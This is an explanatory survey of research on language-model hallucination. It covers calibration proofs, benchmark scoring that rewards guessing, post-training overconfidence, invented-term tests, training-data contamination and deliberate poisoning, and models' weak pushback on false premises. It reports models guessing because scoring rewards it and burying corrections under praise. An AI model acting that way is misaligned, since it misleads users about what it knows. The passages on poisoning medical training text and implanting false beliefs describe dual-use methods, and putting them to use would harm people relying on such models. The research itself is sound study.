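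The extended proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. In the sorting test, half the statements come from real text and half are errors picked at random from E possible ones. Software labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The model's error rate in writing is then at least about twice the software's error rate on the test. Each error that the software labels valid makes up 1/(2E) of the test but at least 1/E of what the model writes. The software also mislabels real statements whose probability falls below the threshold. A calibrated model must give statements below the threshold as much total probability as real text does, and most of those statements are errors. Facts without a pattern can be sorted only by memory, so they also cause errors in writing.

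A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never make anything up, so Kalai and colleagues consider such errors inevitable only for base models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced false statements by deliberately miscalibrating a model to concentrate its probability on facts it had learned well.

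A model can also get facts wrong that appear more than once in its training text. Most publications are mentioned there several times, on résumés and in other papers' references, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Consistent with this, the older model BLOOM answered only a quarter of the questions that had about ten relevant documents.

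### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. One reason that it often doesn't is the way developers score their models. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, a guess earns p points on average, so it pays to guess even at 1%. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average is

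p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must be L = t/(1 − t). The table shows what this does to a model that is 60% confident:

| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
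| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to the second row.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave only partial credit. This scoring can affect a model even if it has no information about the tests, because developers use the scores to choose among training data, designs and methods, and tend to choose those that produce more guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, because it answered almost all of them. But it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

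The 2026 paper tests the incentive with a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1:

| Model | Correct, no safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
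| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard reduced wrong answers by 30 points and correct answers by 7. Most people who rely on the answers would accept that tradeoff, but a developer who ranks methods by accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models.

Kalai and colleagues also told the models the scoring rule with each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

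The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a useful safeguard, but not that developers have turned safeguards down for this reason. Some late-2026 models have low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which suggests that at least some developers now train models to abstain.

### What post-training does to confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the model gave it a low probability, because software can then flag it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of five openly published models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each model answered 22,267 questions, giving only a name each time. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

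The base models each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers, and the post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. These multiples are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. Both tables show a large increase for Qwen3-8B, but in one the count rises from 50 to 1,768 (35 times) and in the other from 92 to 924 (10 times).

Confident correct answers also became more common, so the more useful figure is the share of confident answers that are wrong. It can be worked out for a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers published the model after every stage of post-training:

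| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Wrong, among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Trained on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Then trained on preferences between answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Then trained on tasks with automatic checking | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

If confidence of 95% or more were accurate, at most 5% of these answers would be wrong. The base model meets that standard, but the finished assistant misses it by a wide margin. Some of the preferences used in the type of training in the third row come from human raters, who may favor assertive answers.

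Huang and colleagues then checked how highly the models had ranked the true answer when they gave a wrong one. A model gives every possible token a probability, so the first token of the true answer always has a rank. In samples of 500 confident wrong answers each from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, the median rank was 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen on quiz questions about mostly common facts. On questions about mostly obscure subjects, it was 42 and 16, and the true answer was outside the top 100 in 35% and 19% of cases. The right answer is therefore often near the top when a model is wrong about a common fact, but it may be too far down to recover when the fact is rare.

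Post-training mainly changed how often a model was confident when it was wrong. The correct answer's first token ranked first in 4.1% of confident errors before post-training and 3.8% after, so the ranks alone do not show that post-training suppressed the correct answer. (An error can begin with the correct token when the right and wrong names start the same way.)

Kalai and Vempala expected a loss of calibration to accompany fewer errors, but here it accompanied more confident errors. The two results are compatible because losing calibration helps if the probability moves to well-learned facts or to "I don't know", and harms if it moves to whichever wrong name was already slightly more likely. The questions also asked only for a name, which gave the models little room to abstain, and all five models are small. Older OpenAI measurements, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, show that a larger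 model, GPT-4, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterward.

### What models write about invented terms

Checking a claim about a rare subject requires someone who knows the subject. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid this in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking models about things that do not exist, so any description is a fabrication. Their software recombines pieces of real terms and names to produce inventions such as "entermolecule chemistry", from "nuclear chemistry", and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". It then discards anything that appears in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, leaving 62,411 invented terms and names.

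The fabrication rate is the share of replies that do not abstain, as judged by another model. These are the rates for a sample of invented technical, medical and legal terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |

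Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always identified an invented term as fake when asked directly whether it existed, but explained it about a third of the time when asked what it meant. A newcomer who has misremembered a term is much more likely to ask what it means. For invented names of events, places and works, though, the model fabricated answers to both questions about 29% of the time.

Some of these "fabrications" are reasonable guesses. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" is an invented term, but levamisole is a real drug, and a reply that described a skin inflammation caused by it would count against the model. But abstentions are not always harmless. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found that 11 included false information about a related subject.

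To test whether invented terms can stand in for rare ones, they also asked about real terms and names that appear at most 15 times in the text collection, and about common ones that appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject set, the abstention rate for invented items correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare items and at 0.32 with the rate for common ones. A model that readily explains invented terms will therefore probably attempt rare ones too, though the comparison does not measure how many of those attempts are correct. Abstention rates for invented and rare items may also differ, since models in the HalluHard experiments abstained more often on made-up items than on obscure real ones. A low fabrication rate on invented terms could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is with a real niche subject. The models tested are also no longer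 current, and Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps newer assistants recognize that a term does not exist.

### From one answer to twenty claims

An explanation often needs many more than the five facts in the earlier estimate. If it makes twenty independent claims, each 97% likely to be correct, the chance that all are correct is

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54.

Almost half of such explanations would contain at least one error, even though the model would get an excellent score on a test of single claims. The model would have to get 99.7% of its claims right for 95% of its explanations to be free of errors.

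Real errors tend to cluster, though, even within a single name. Huang and colleagues explain that once a model writes a wrong first token, the rest of the wrong name follows almost automatically.

The share of error-free explanations could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Twenty claims at 97% accuracy contain 0.6 errors on average, so if no two errors ever fell in the same explanation, 60% of explanations would have one error and 40% would have none. If all twenty claims were always right or wrong together, 97% of explanations would be error-free. As an intermediate case, suppose a model misunderstands 5% of questions and gets half the claims in those explanations wrong. Its other claims must then be correct about 99.5% of the time to keep the average at 97%. About 85% of its explanations would be error-free, and one in twenty would have around ten errors. The 54% figure is best read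 as an illustration of how quickly small error rates add up, since it could be far off for any actual model.

Claims also differ in difficulty. Suppose seventeen of the twenty are 99% likely to be correct and the other three, perhaps a clause number, a measured value and an unusual condition, are 85% likely. The average is still about 97%, but the chance that all twenty are correct is 52%. If the model leaves out the three doubtful claims, the chance that the rest are all correct is 84%. The model can't do this on a short-answer test, and Kalai and colleagues observe that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for omitting dubious details. Omission is also risky in an explanation, because the reader may need the unusual condition.

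### What reasoning can repair

Some gaps in a model's memory do not matter, because the model can work out the missing fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, and a model that reasons step by step before answering can correct many such errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

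A model can check for several of the subtle errors in radio the same way. Besides accounting for the missing 25 watts, it can test the claim that a two-wire line approaches 83 ohms by considering what happens when the wires touch. An extreme case like this one often reveals a dropped condition, even one that few documents mention.

A model cannot deduce the number of a clause in a standard or a result from listening tests, such as the increase in level that doubles loudness. It has to remember such facts, look them up or abstain. The reasoning models in Jung and Gonen's tests were not especially good at abstaining. They usually did well when asked whether a term existed, but often fabricated a meaning for it. More reasoning seems to have helped somewhat. GPT-OSS-20B explained 55% of the invented terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at its medium one, although these figures exclude runs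 that never reached a final answer.

Reasoning also depends on its premises. A model that has learned the rule "reflected power is lost power" can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer of 75 watts.

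## What happens when much of the text on a subject is wrong?

The proofs about facts that appear only once assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and in some subjects the same few errors keep recurring. **Contaminated training data** is training text that contains many repeated errors, myths or machine-written falsehoods about a subject. A model can learn a falsehood from such text as thoroughly as it learns facts.

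Wrong text causes different mistakes than missing knowledge does. Badhe and colleagues explain that when a fact is rare, a model tends to give a generally likely answer, such as describing someone born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant. These guesses often change from one attempt to the next, which is why comparing two answers caught so many errors in the SimpleQA experiment. A myth learned from many documents will probably appear in both answers, so the comparison will miss it. Training a model to abstain when its confidence is low won't help either if it is confident in the myth.

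### How a few copies can outvote the truth

Small subjects are vulnerable because it takes so little text to change the majority. Suppose 40 documents discuss a claim in a niche subject, and 15 of them repeat a myth that the other 25 correct. Then 30 websites publish their own versions of one bad article. The table compares this with a well-known subject that starts with the same proportions:

| | Niche subject | Well-known subject |
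|---|---|---|
| Documents that repeat the myth | 15 | 3,750 |
| Documents that correct it | 25 | 6,250 |
| Share that repeat the myth | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Share after 30 more copies | 64.3% | 37.7% |

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would now state the niche myth almost two-thirds of the time. If it instead always gave the most probable answer, it would go from never stating the myth to always stating it. The count is simplified, because developers usually remove exact duplicates and a document that corrects a myth usually states it first. But frequency does affect what models answer, as it did in BLOOM's quiz answers, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the effect of frequency on recall emerges early in training.

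Wrong documents do less harm when their errors differ. Suppose 40 of 100 documents are right and the other 60 are split evenly among twelve errors. Each error then appears in only five documents, so the right answer is easily the most common. If all 60 contain the same error, that error is more common than the right answer.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this difference by training small models from scratch on worked mathematics problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error-generating software could have written:

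share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(all possible wrong solutions)]

A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% against random errors but 49% against consistent ones. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast. Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the correct solution had a 36% share, above the 20% that copying would give. But when 60% of the solutions consistently followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

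The result for consistent errors also held in ordinary prose. When half of the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training text had "Japan" in place of every "France" and "Tokyo" in place of every "Paris", models preferred the true version in slightly less than half of the comparisons. The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem. Models still preferred the correct solution over the false one in 56% of comparisons, and Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the smallest did not favor correct solutions even over random errors in the main test.

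### What happened to popular misconceptions

Early large models repeated many popular myths. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, on subjects from health and law to superstition, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tried draft questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them first. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statement, so "no comment" passed.

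At best, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong, which could have created this pattern, but the pattern also appeared in another family of models that they had not used to choose questions. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. The most likely explanation is that larger models had learned the training text more accurately, including its myths.

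The pattern has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which revises the test, reports that by early 2025 the highest scorers were often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small models may still struggle. In *TriEval* (2026), three models scored from 40% to 83% and had the most trouble with widely repeated myths. With only 30 questions, though, chance could move each score by about 15 points.

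High scores on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a few simple rules could pick the right answer 79.6% of the time without using the questions. The questions have also been public since 2021, so they have probably leaked into training data.

Models that improve on famous myths may not improve on obscure ones. Many published pages explain that broken mirrors don't bring bad luck, and developers know to check for such errors. Fewer pages correct a false rule about feed lines or loudness, and tests are much less likely to include it. Lin and colleagues warned that a strong score does not imply truthfulness in a specialized field.

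### How much false text is enough?

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University investigated this in medicine by deliberately putting false text into a training collection. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), from the American health agency AHRQ, summarizes their *Nature Medicine* paper. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which accounted for about 4.5% of the documents in a widely used collection called the Pile. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with misinformation, trained models on the result, and then tried smaller amounts.

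When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. A model trained on the original text also makes medical errors, so the misinformation did not cause all of these. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts the increase in harmful content at 4.8%. Models trained with the misinformation did about as well as models trained without it on five standard medical tests, so those tests did not reveal the problem. Further training and changes to the prompt did not fix it.

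The 0.001% is a share of the whole collection, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. The 60 topics together made up about 4.5% of the documents, so an average topic made up about 0.075%. If all the false text concerned one such topic, it would be roughly 1.3% of the text on that topic (0.001/0.075). This is still a small share, but it is more than a thousand times larger than 0.001%. In a collection of 2 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 20 million tokens, which is probably more than the entire literature of some niche subjects.

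In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly a falsehood persists in a model that has learned it. They further trained finished assistants, mainly Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on machine-written papers, news articles and textbook passages that all supported one false claim. A full run used 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some of the claims resembled the subtle errors of a niche subject, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

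Models usually began to answer in line with the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. They also applied the claim to other tasks. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven.

The falsehoods were hard to correct. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, which reduced the false answers only slightly. A second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation, with little success except on the most implausible claims. In a separate test, a reasoning model did no better when it reasoned for longer. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. Even reasoning that can fill in a fact missing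 from a model's memory may do little to correct a false premise that many documents support. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were easier to correct, but few myths in a technical hobby are that implausible.

In health, a model may also make a myth more convincing by explaining it. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that models frequently add causes and scientific-sounding language to false claims, which makes the claims seem more plausible and easier to remember.

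### From laboratory text to forums and product pages

None of these experiments used text about radio or audio, and none measured how much of the text on those subjects is wrong. It is reasonable to infer that hobby forums and product marketing contaminate training data in the same way, but the experiments don't show it. Hobbyists repeat rules they learned from one another, and a company may keep repeating a claim that helps sell its products. The errors also tend to be consistent, and Krestnikov's models did not filter out consistent errors. For example, people who think a high standing wave ratio wastes power mostly make the same mistake.

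Wrong text may do less harm in practice than in the experiments, because forums contain corrections as well as myths, and developers filter their training text. Slocum and colleagues gave their models thousands of consistent documents, concentrated at the end of training, while a real myth appears alongside competing accounts throughout training. However, their documents often had to override something the model already knew, and a model may know little that contradicts a niche myth.

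Machine-written text could make contamination worse. The medical experiment and the one by Slocum and colleagues both used machine-written false documents, so models can learn falsehoods from such text. If a website publishes a model's mistaken explanation and a developer later collects the page, the next model has one more copy of the mistake to learn from. In a subject with 40 relevant documents, a single website with a few dozen generated articles could change which claim most of the documents support. Neither experiment shows how often models' published mistakes end up in training data.

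### Can models favor reliable sources?

If models learned more from good sources than from bad ones, a few accurate handbooks could outweigh many careless web pages. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence that they do. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, which stood for its source. Statements from one source agreed with questions and answers that the model also trained on, and statements from the other contradicted them.

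The model then trained on new statements, with no questions to check them against. It absorbed more from the source that had been reliable earlier. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. However, when the researchers asked directly whom a made-up name referred to, the model did better with statements from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable one.

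Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models learned the falsehood about equally well each time. On some tests, the models learned it less well when everyday language replaced technical language. It mattered most that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly.

The two findings can both be true, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model direct evidence about which source was reliable, which a reputable name alone does not provide. In ordinary training text, evidence about a source is scattered. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how well models judge sources, points out that models often don't see several documents together during training, let alone several on the same subject.

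Models have a better chance of comparing sources when the documents are in the prompt, as they are after a web search. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly published models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the information from the less credible sources could reverse that preference. A search on a niche subject that returns one handbook and six forum posts with the same myth could therefore lead to a wrong answer, even if the model normally favors handbooks.

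Preferring institutional sources isn't always right either, because respected handbooks and magazines have printed some of the radio myths. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a November 2026 review, lists choosing between conflicting sources as an unresolved problem. It proposes giving models the same question, sometimes with a true update and sometimes with a plausible false one. Without the false updates, a model that had only become easier to persuade could appear to have become better at judging sources.

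### When the question contains the error

People who have read a myth may also put it in their questions. A newcomer who has read that reflections waste power might ask for articles on recovering it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to such errors in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned the wrong options in an academic multiple-choice test into 2,685 false statements. In some prompts, they asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student wanted study resources related to the statement, or a professor wanted academic papers.

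When the user wanted resources or papers, 65.3% of the responses disputed the false statement in some way. Most models disputed false statements less often in these cases than when the user asked directly, so they sometimes failed to mention errors they could identify. Models were also less likely to object when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports a similar failure in medicine, where models complied with illogical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognize the flaw.

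Many of the objections were easy to miss. Typically, fewer than half of the responses that disputed a statement said outright that it was wrong. The others used phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Overall, 29.4% of responses mixed objections with praise or agreement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%. The average response was about 47 lines long, and only two or three of those lines contained an objection.

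To test whether readers noticed, the researchers showed responses to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably lowered the ratings. Even after those corrections, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect objections, both figures were about 29%. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by an indirect objection had a significant effect, which is harder to explain.

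Starting the model's response with "Wait a minute" made models object to false statements more often, and in English some did as well as when they were asked directly whether a statement was true. It also made them object to some true statements. A user can get much of the same benefit by asking whether a claim is true before asking for advice that depends on it, but only if the model has learned the right answer. The false statements in this test came from standard academic subjects, where correct accounts are plentiful. In a subject where much of the text is wrong, the model may repeat the error even when asked directly.

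## How do models do in psychoacoustics, amateur radio and niche engineering?

Few researchers have tested models on these subjects directly, and those who have mostly used multiple-choice questions. Software can grade such questions in seconds, but they measure only whether a model can pick the right answer, not whether it can explain it correctly.

### Sound and hearing

In *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built AKB-2000, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about sound. They divided the field into 48 narrow subjects in six categories and wrote guidelines for each. Three commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) then drafted questions with four options each. Two people with a background in audio checked every draft, and only questions that both approved went into the test. Some are as simple as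 whether two words rhyme, while others concern the properties of different types of noise. The test covers much more than psychoacoustics, so an overall score is weak evidence of how well a model understands loudness.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the average score of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. "Paralinguistic" questions are about what a voice conveys besides words, such as anger.

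| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Open-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 96 | 96 | 95 | 79 |
| Sound | 96 | 95 | 96 | 77 |
| Audio quality | 97 | 95 | 94 | 76 |
| Paralinguistic | 96 | 94 | 94 | 74 |
| Technical | 95 | 92 | 88 | 65 |
| Phonetic | 95 | 94 | 90 | 61 |
| All questions | 96 | 94 | 93 | 73 |

The open-weight models ranged from 46% for Llama 2 7B to 86% for Phi-4 14B. All of them had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't represent the best open-weight models of late 2026.

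The three models that drafted the questions scored from 94% to 96%. Lu and colleagues treat these scores as an approximate upper bound because the models had helped write the test. A model is unlikely to draft a question about a fact it has never learned, and the human checkers could reject bad drafts but couldn't add questions that the models had missed. Requiring both checkers to approve each question probably also removed some disputed points, where subtle errors are most likely. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which drafted no questions, scored 93% and 92%, though they come from the same developers as two of the drafters.

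Questions about how words sound were the hardest. The open-weight models averaged 49% on rhyme and 49% on syllables and stress, where random guessing would get 25%. Lu and colleagues explain that a model trained on text learns which words have related meanings but isn't trained on their sounds. "Flour" and "flower" sound the same but are spelled differently and appear in different contexts. The commercial models got at least 89% of the phonetic questions right, so other training seems able to close most of the gap.

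In Lu and colleagues' results, technical questions were the weakest category for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Open-weight models averaged only three points higher on technical questions than on phonetic ones, although the paper says phonetic scores trail every other category by 10 to 15 points. For someone who wants an explanation of audio equipment, weakness on technical questions matters more than trouble with rhymes.

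Models scored much lower when they had to apply their knowledge to particular recordings. Lu and colleagues gave the same three commercial models written descriptions of recordings, along with questions from two existing audio tests, and the models scored between 70% and 72%. Part of the drop must come from the descriptions, which Gemini wrote, because they could not capture all of the sound.

LLMpedia is an encyclopedia written entirely by language models. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, wrote its *psychoacoustics* article from memory, without any answer options to choose from. The article carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. It begins with a correct definition, then turns into lists of famous names. It includes Christiaan Huygens among scientists who worked at institutions such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which opened more than 150 years after he died. It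 also credits Nikola Tesla with a significant role in the understanding of sound perception.

These errors are not subtle, and the article makes few technical claims that could be subtly wrong. It mentions loudness and pitch but does not explain how either depends on the physical sound. It also doesn't cover decibels, hearing thresholds or masking, in which one sound hides another.

### Amateur radio

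Nobody appears to have published models' scores on an amateur radio exam, although the American exams would be easy to use. NCVEC, the association of the groups that coordinate volunteer examiners, publishes the whole question pool for each of the three license classes (Technician, General and Extra). Each exam has 35 or 50 questions from its pool, and the pass mark is 74%.

A high score on the amateur radio question pools would be hard to interpret because the pools are so easy to find. *View Question Pool*, a study page, prints the letter of the correct answer beside each question. Willison's *Ham radio general exam question pool as JSON* provides all 429 General questions in machine-readable form. Developers who collect text from the web have probably collected these questions many times, causing large-scale test leakage.

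A model would not even need to memorize the whole pool. Suppose it has memorized a share m of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its expected score is

m + (1 − m)/4, which reaches 74% when m ≈ 0.65.

A model that had memorized the answers to about 280 General questions would therefore score at the pass mark on average, even if it could not work out any answers itself.

*Percy*, by the GitHub user testaco, describes software that would run the experiment. It draws random exams according to the official rules, gives models the questions, including those with diagrams, and marks the answers. The documentation explains the method but gives no results. It includes a GPT-4 score of 85.71%, but only as an example of the file format. Percy can also have a model write a handbook on the exam topics for other models to consult as they answer, so any mistake in the handbook could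 end up in their answers.

Newly written questions would make a better test. NCVEC's *2026-2030 Technician Question Pool Public Release* (2026) replaced the previous Technician pool. Corrections dated February 19, 2026 reworded four of its questions. A model trained before the release cannot have memorized questions that first appeared in it, although a new pool may repeat many old ones.

The British exams may offer questions that are still private. In May, the national radio society announced that the entire question bank for the Full exam, the highest level, was online (RSGB, 2026). It published only mock papers for the two lower levels, which suggests that the real questions remain unpublished. The blog post *Practice using the real Full Exam question bank* (2026) also reports that the lower-level banks were not available. Its author took a mock Full exam without preparation, 48 years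 after passing the old licensing exam, and scored 88%. The score shows that general knowledge of electronics helps a lot on this test, though one retired exam-taker is not an adequate human baseline.

Researchers can also alter the public questions to test whether models can apply the concepts or have memorized the answers. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) did this for software testing, and the best models' scores dropped. In a radio exam, a question about a standing wave ratio of 3:1 could become one about 2.5:1, which would be no harder for a model that can apply the formula. The same check would suit other small fields with public exams, such as reactor operation. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) took all the questions in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* from public documents.

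An old ChatGPT answer shows the kind of error that an exam score may not reveal. A Stack Overflow user called Someone asked ChatGPT to explain the American amateur radio license classes, then listed six mistakes in what the user called a "seemingly very well-written answer". ChatGPT named the three classes in the right order and correctly said that volunteer examiners run the exam. But it said Technicians may not use the high-frequency bands, when they may use small parts of some. It gave Extra licensees higher power limits than General licensees, when the limits are the same. It also listed digital modes and satellites as Extra class privileges, although Technicians may use both.

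Most of these mistakes extend a true pattern too far. Each higher license does add privileges, mainly more frequencies, but the answer extended this to power, equipment and modes. A beginner who believed this and wanted to talk through a satellite might study for two unnecessary exams. This is one user's account of one answer from an obsolete model, so it doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes.

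LLMpedia's *ham radio* article, also written by Llama 3.3 70B, has similar errors. It says ARRL and RSGB "support and regulate" the hobby, but later correctly names government agencies as the regulators. It also dates the founding of both societies to the 1920s, about a decade too late. The article lists antenna theory as an exam topic but doesn't explain any of it.

A chatbot made for radio amateurs may still give subtly wrong explanations. *Your AI Ham Radio Buddy* (Williams, 2026) describes HamGPT, which can look up call signs and current propagation reports but did not seem to have access to books or magazine articles. If it had no such access, its explanation of a feed line would depend on what the underlying model learned in training, however good its live data are.

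### Engineering tests and a small field

Several engineering tests avoid the circularity of AKB-2000 by using questions that people wrote. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) used 433 electrical and computer engineering questions from the 2024 and 2025 national exams. The questions cover circuits, electronics, power systems and control, and many require the model to read a diagram. The models fell into two distinct groups by accuracy, and asking the questions in Persian or English made little difference.

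*QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, collects some of its questions through a public website. Contributors see whether models can answer their questions, and they earn more points when more of the leading models fail. This makes the test demanding, but its scores, like those from AA-Omniscience, don't apply to everyday questions.

Some telecommunications tests have had less human involvement. For *ORAN-Bench-13K* (2024), now mainly of historical interest, one copy of Gemini 1.5 wrote questions from the technical specifications for a type of mobile network. A second copy checked each question by answering it from the same passage. If both copies misread the passage in the same way, the misreading would become the official answer. *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering* (2025) argues that accuracy alone is not enough. If a model's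 answers to the same question vary, a user who asks only once may get a wrong answer.

The clearest results for a small field come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Radau (2026), in *MRI-Eval*, tested models on 1,365 questions from textbooks, manuals and programming courses for scanners made by GE, and Radau's own experience as a medical physicist. The models first chose among four options. Then four of the five models answered the same questions in their own words, with no options, and another model graded the answers. These are the percentages they got right:

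| Subject | Claude Opus 4.6, options | Claude Opus 4.6, no options | GPT-5.4, options | GPT-5.4, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and contrast | 100 | 96 | 100 | 96 |
| Pulse sequences | 97 | 82 | 98 | 78 |
| Safety | 99 | 68 | 99 | 69 |
| GE domain knowledge | 97 | 47 | 96 | 39 |
| GE scanner operations | 93 | 27 | 95 | 30 |
| All questions | 97 | 61 | 97 | 60 |

With answer options, the models look reliable even in their weakest subject. Without them, both models still did very well on relaxation and contrast, the basic physics that determines how bright each tissue appears, but they were wrong most of the time on the operation of a particular company's scanners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same overall scores, at 95% with options and 58% without. Llama 3.3 70B, which generated the two LLMpedia articles, scored 93% with options and 37% without.

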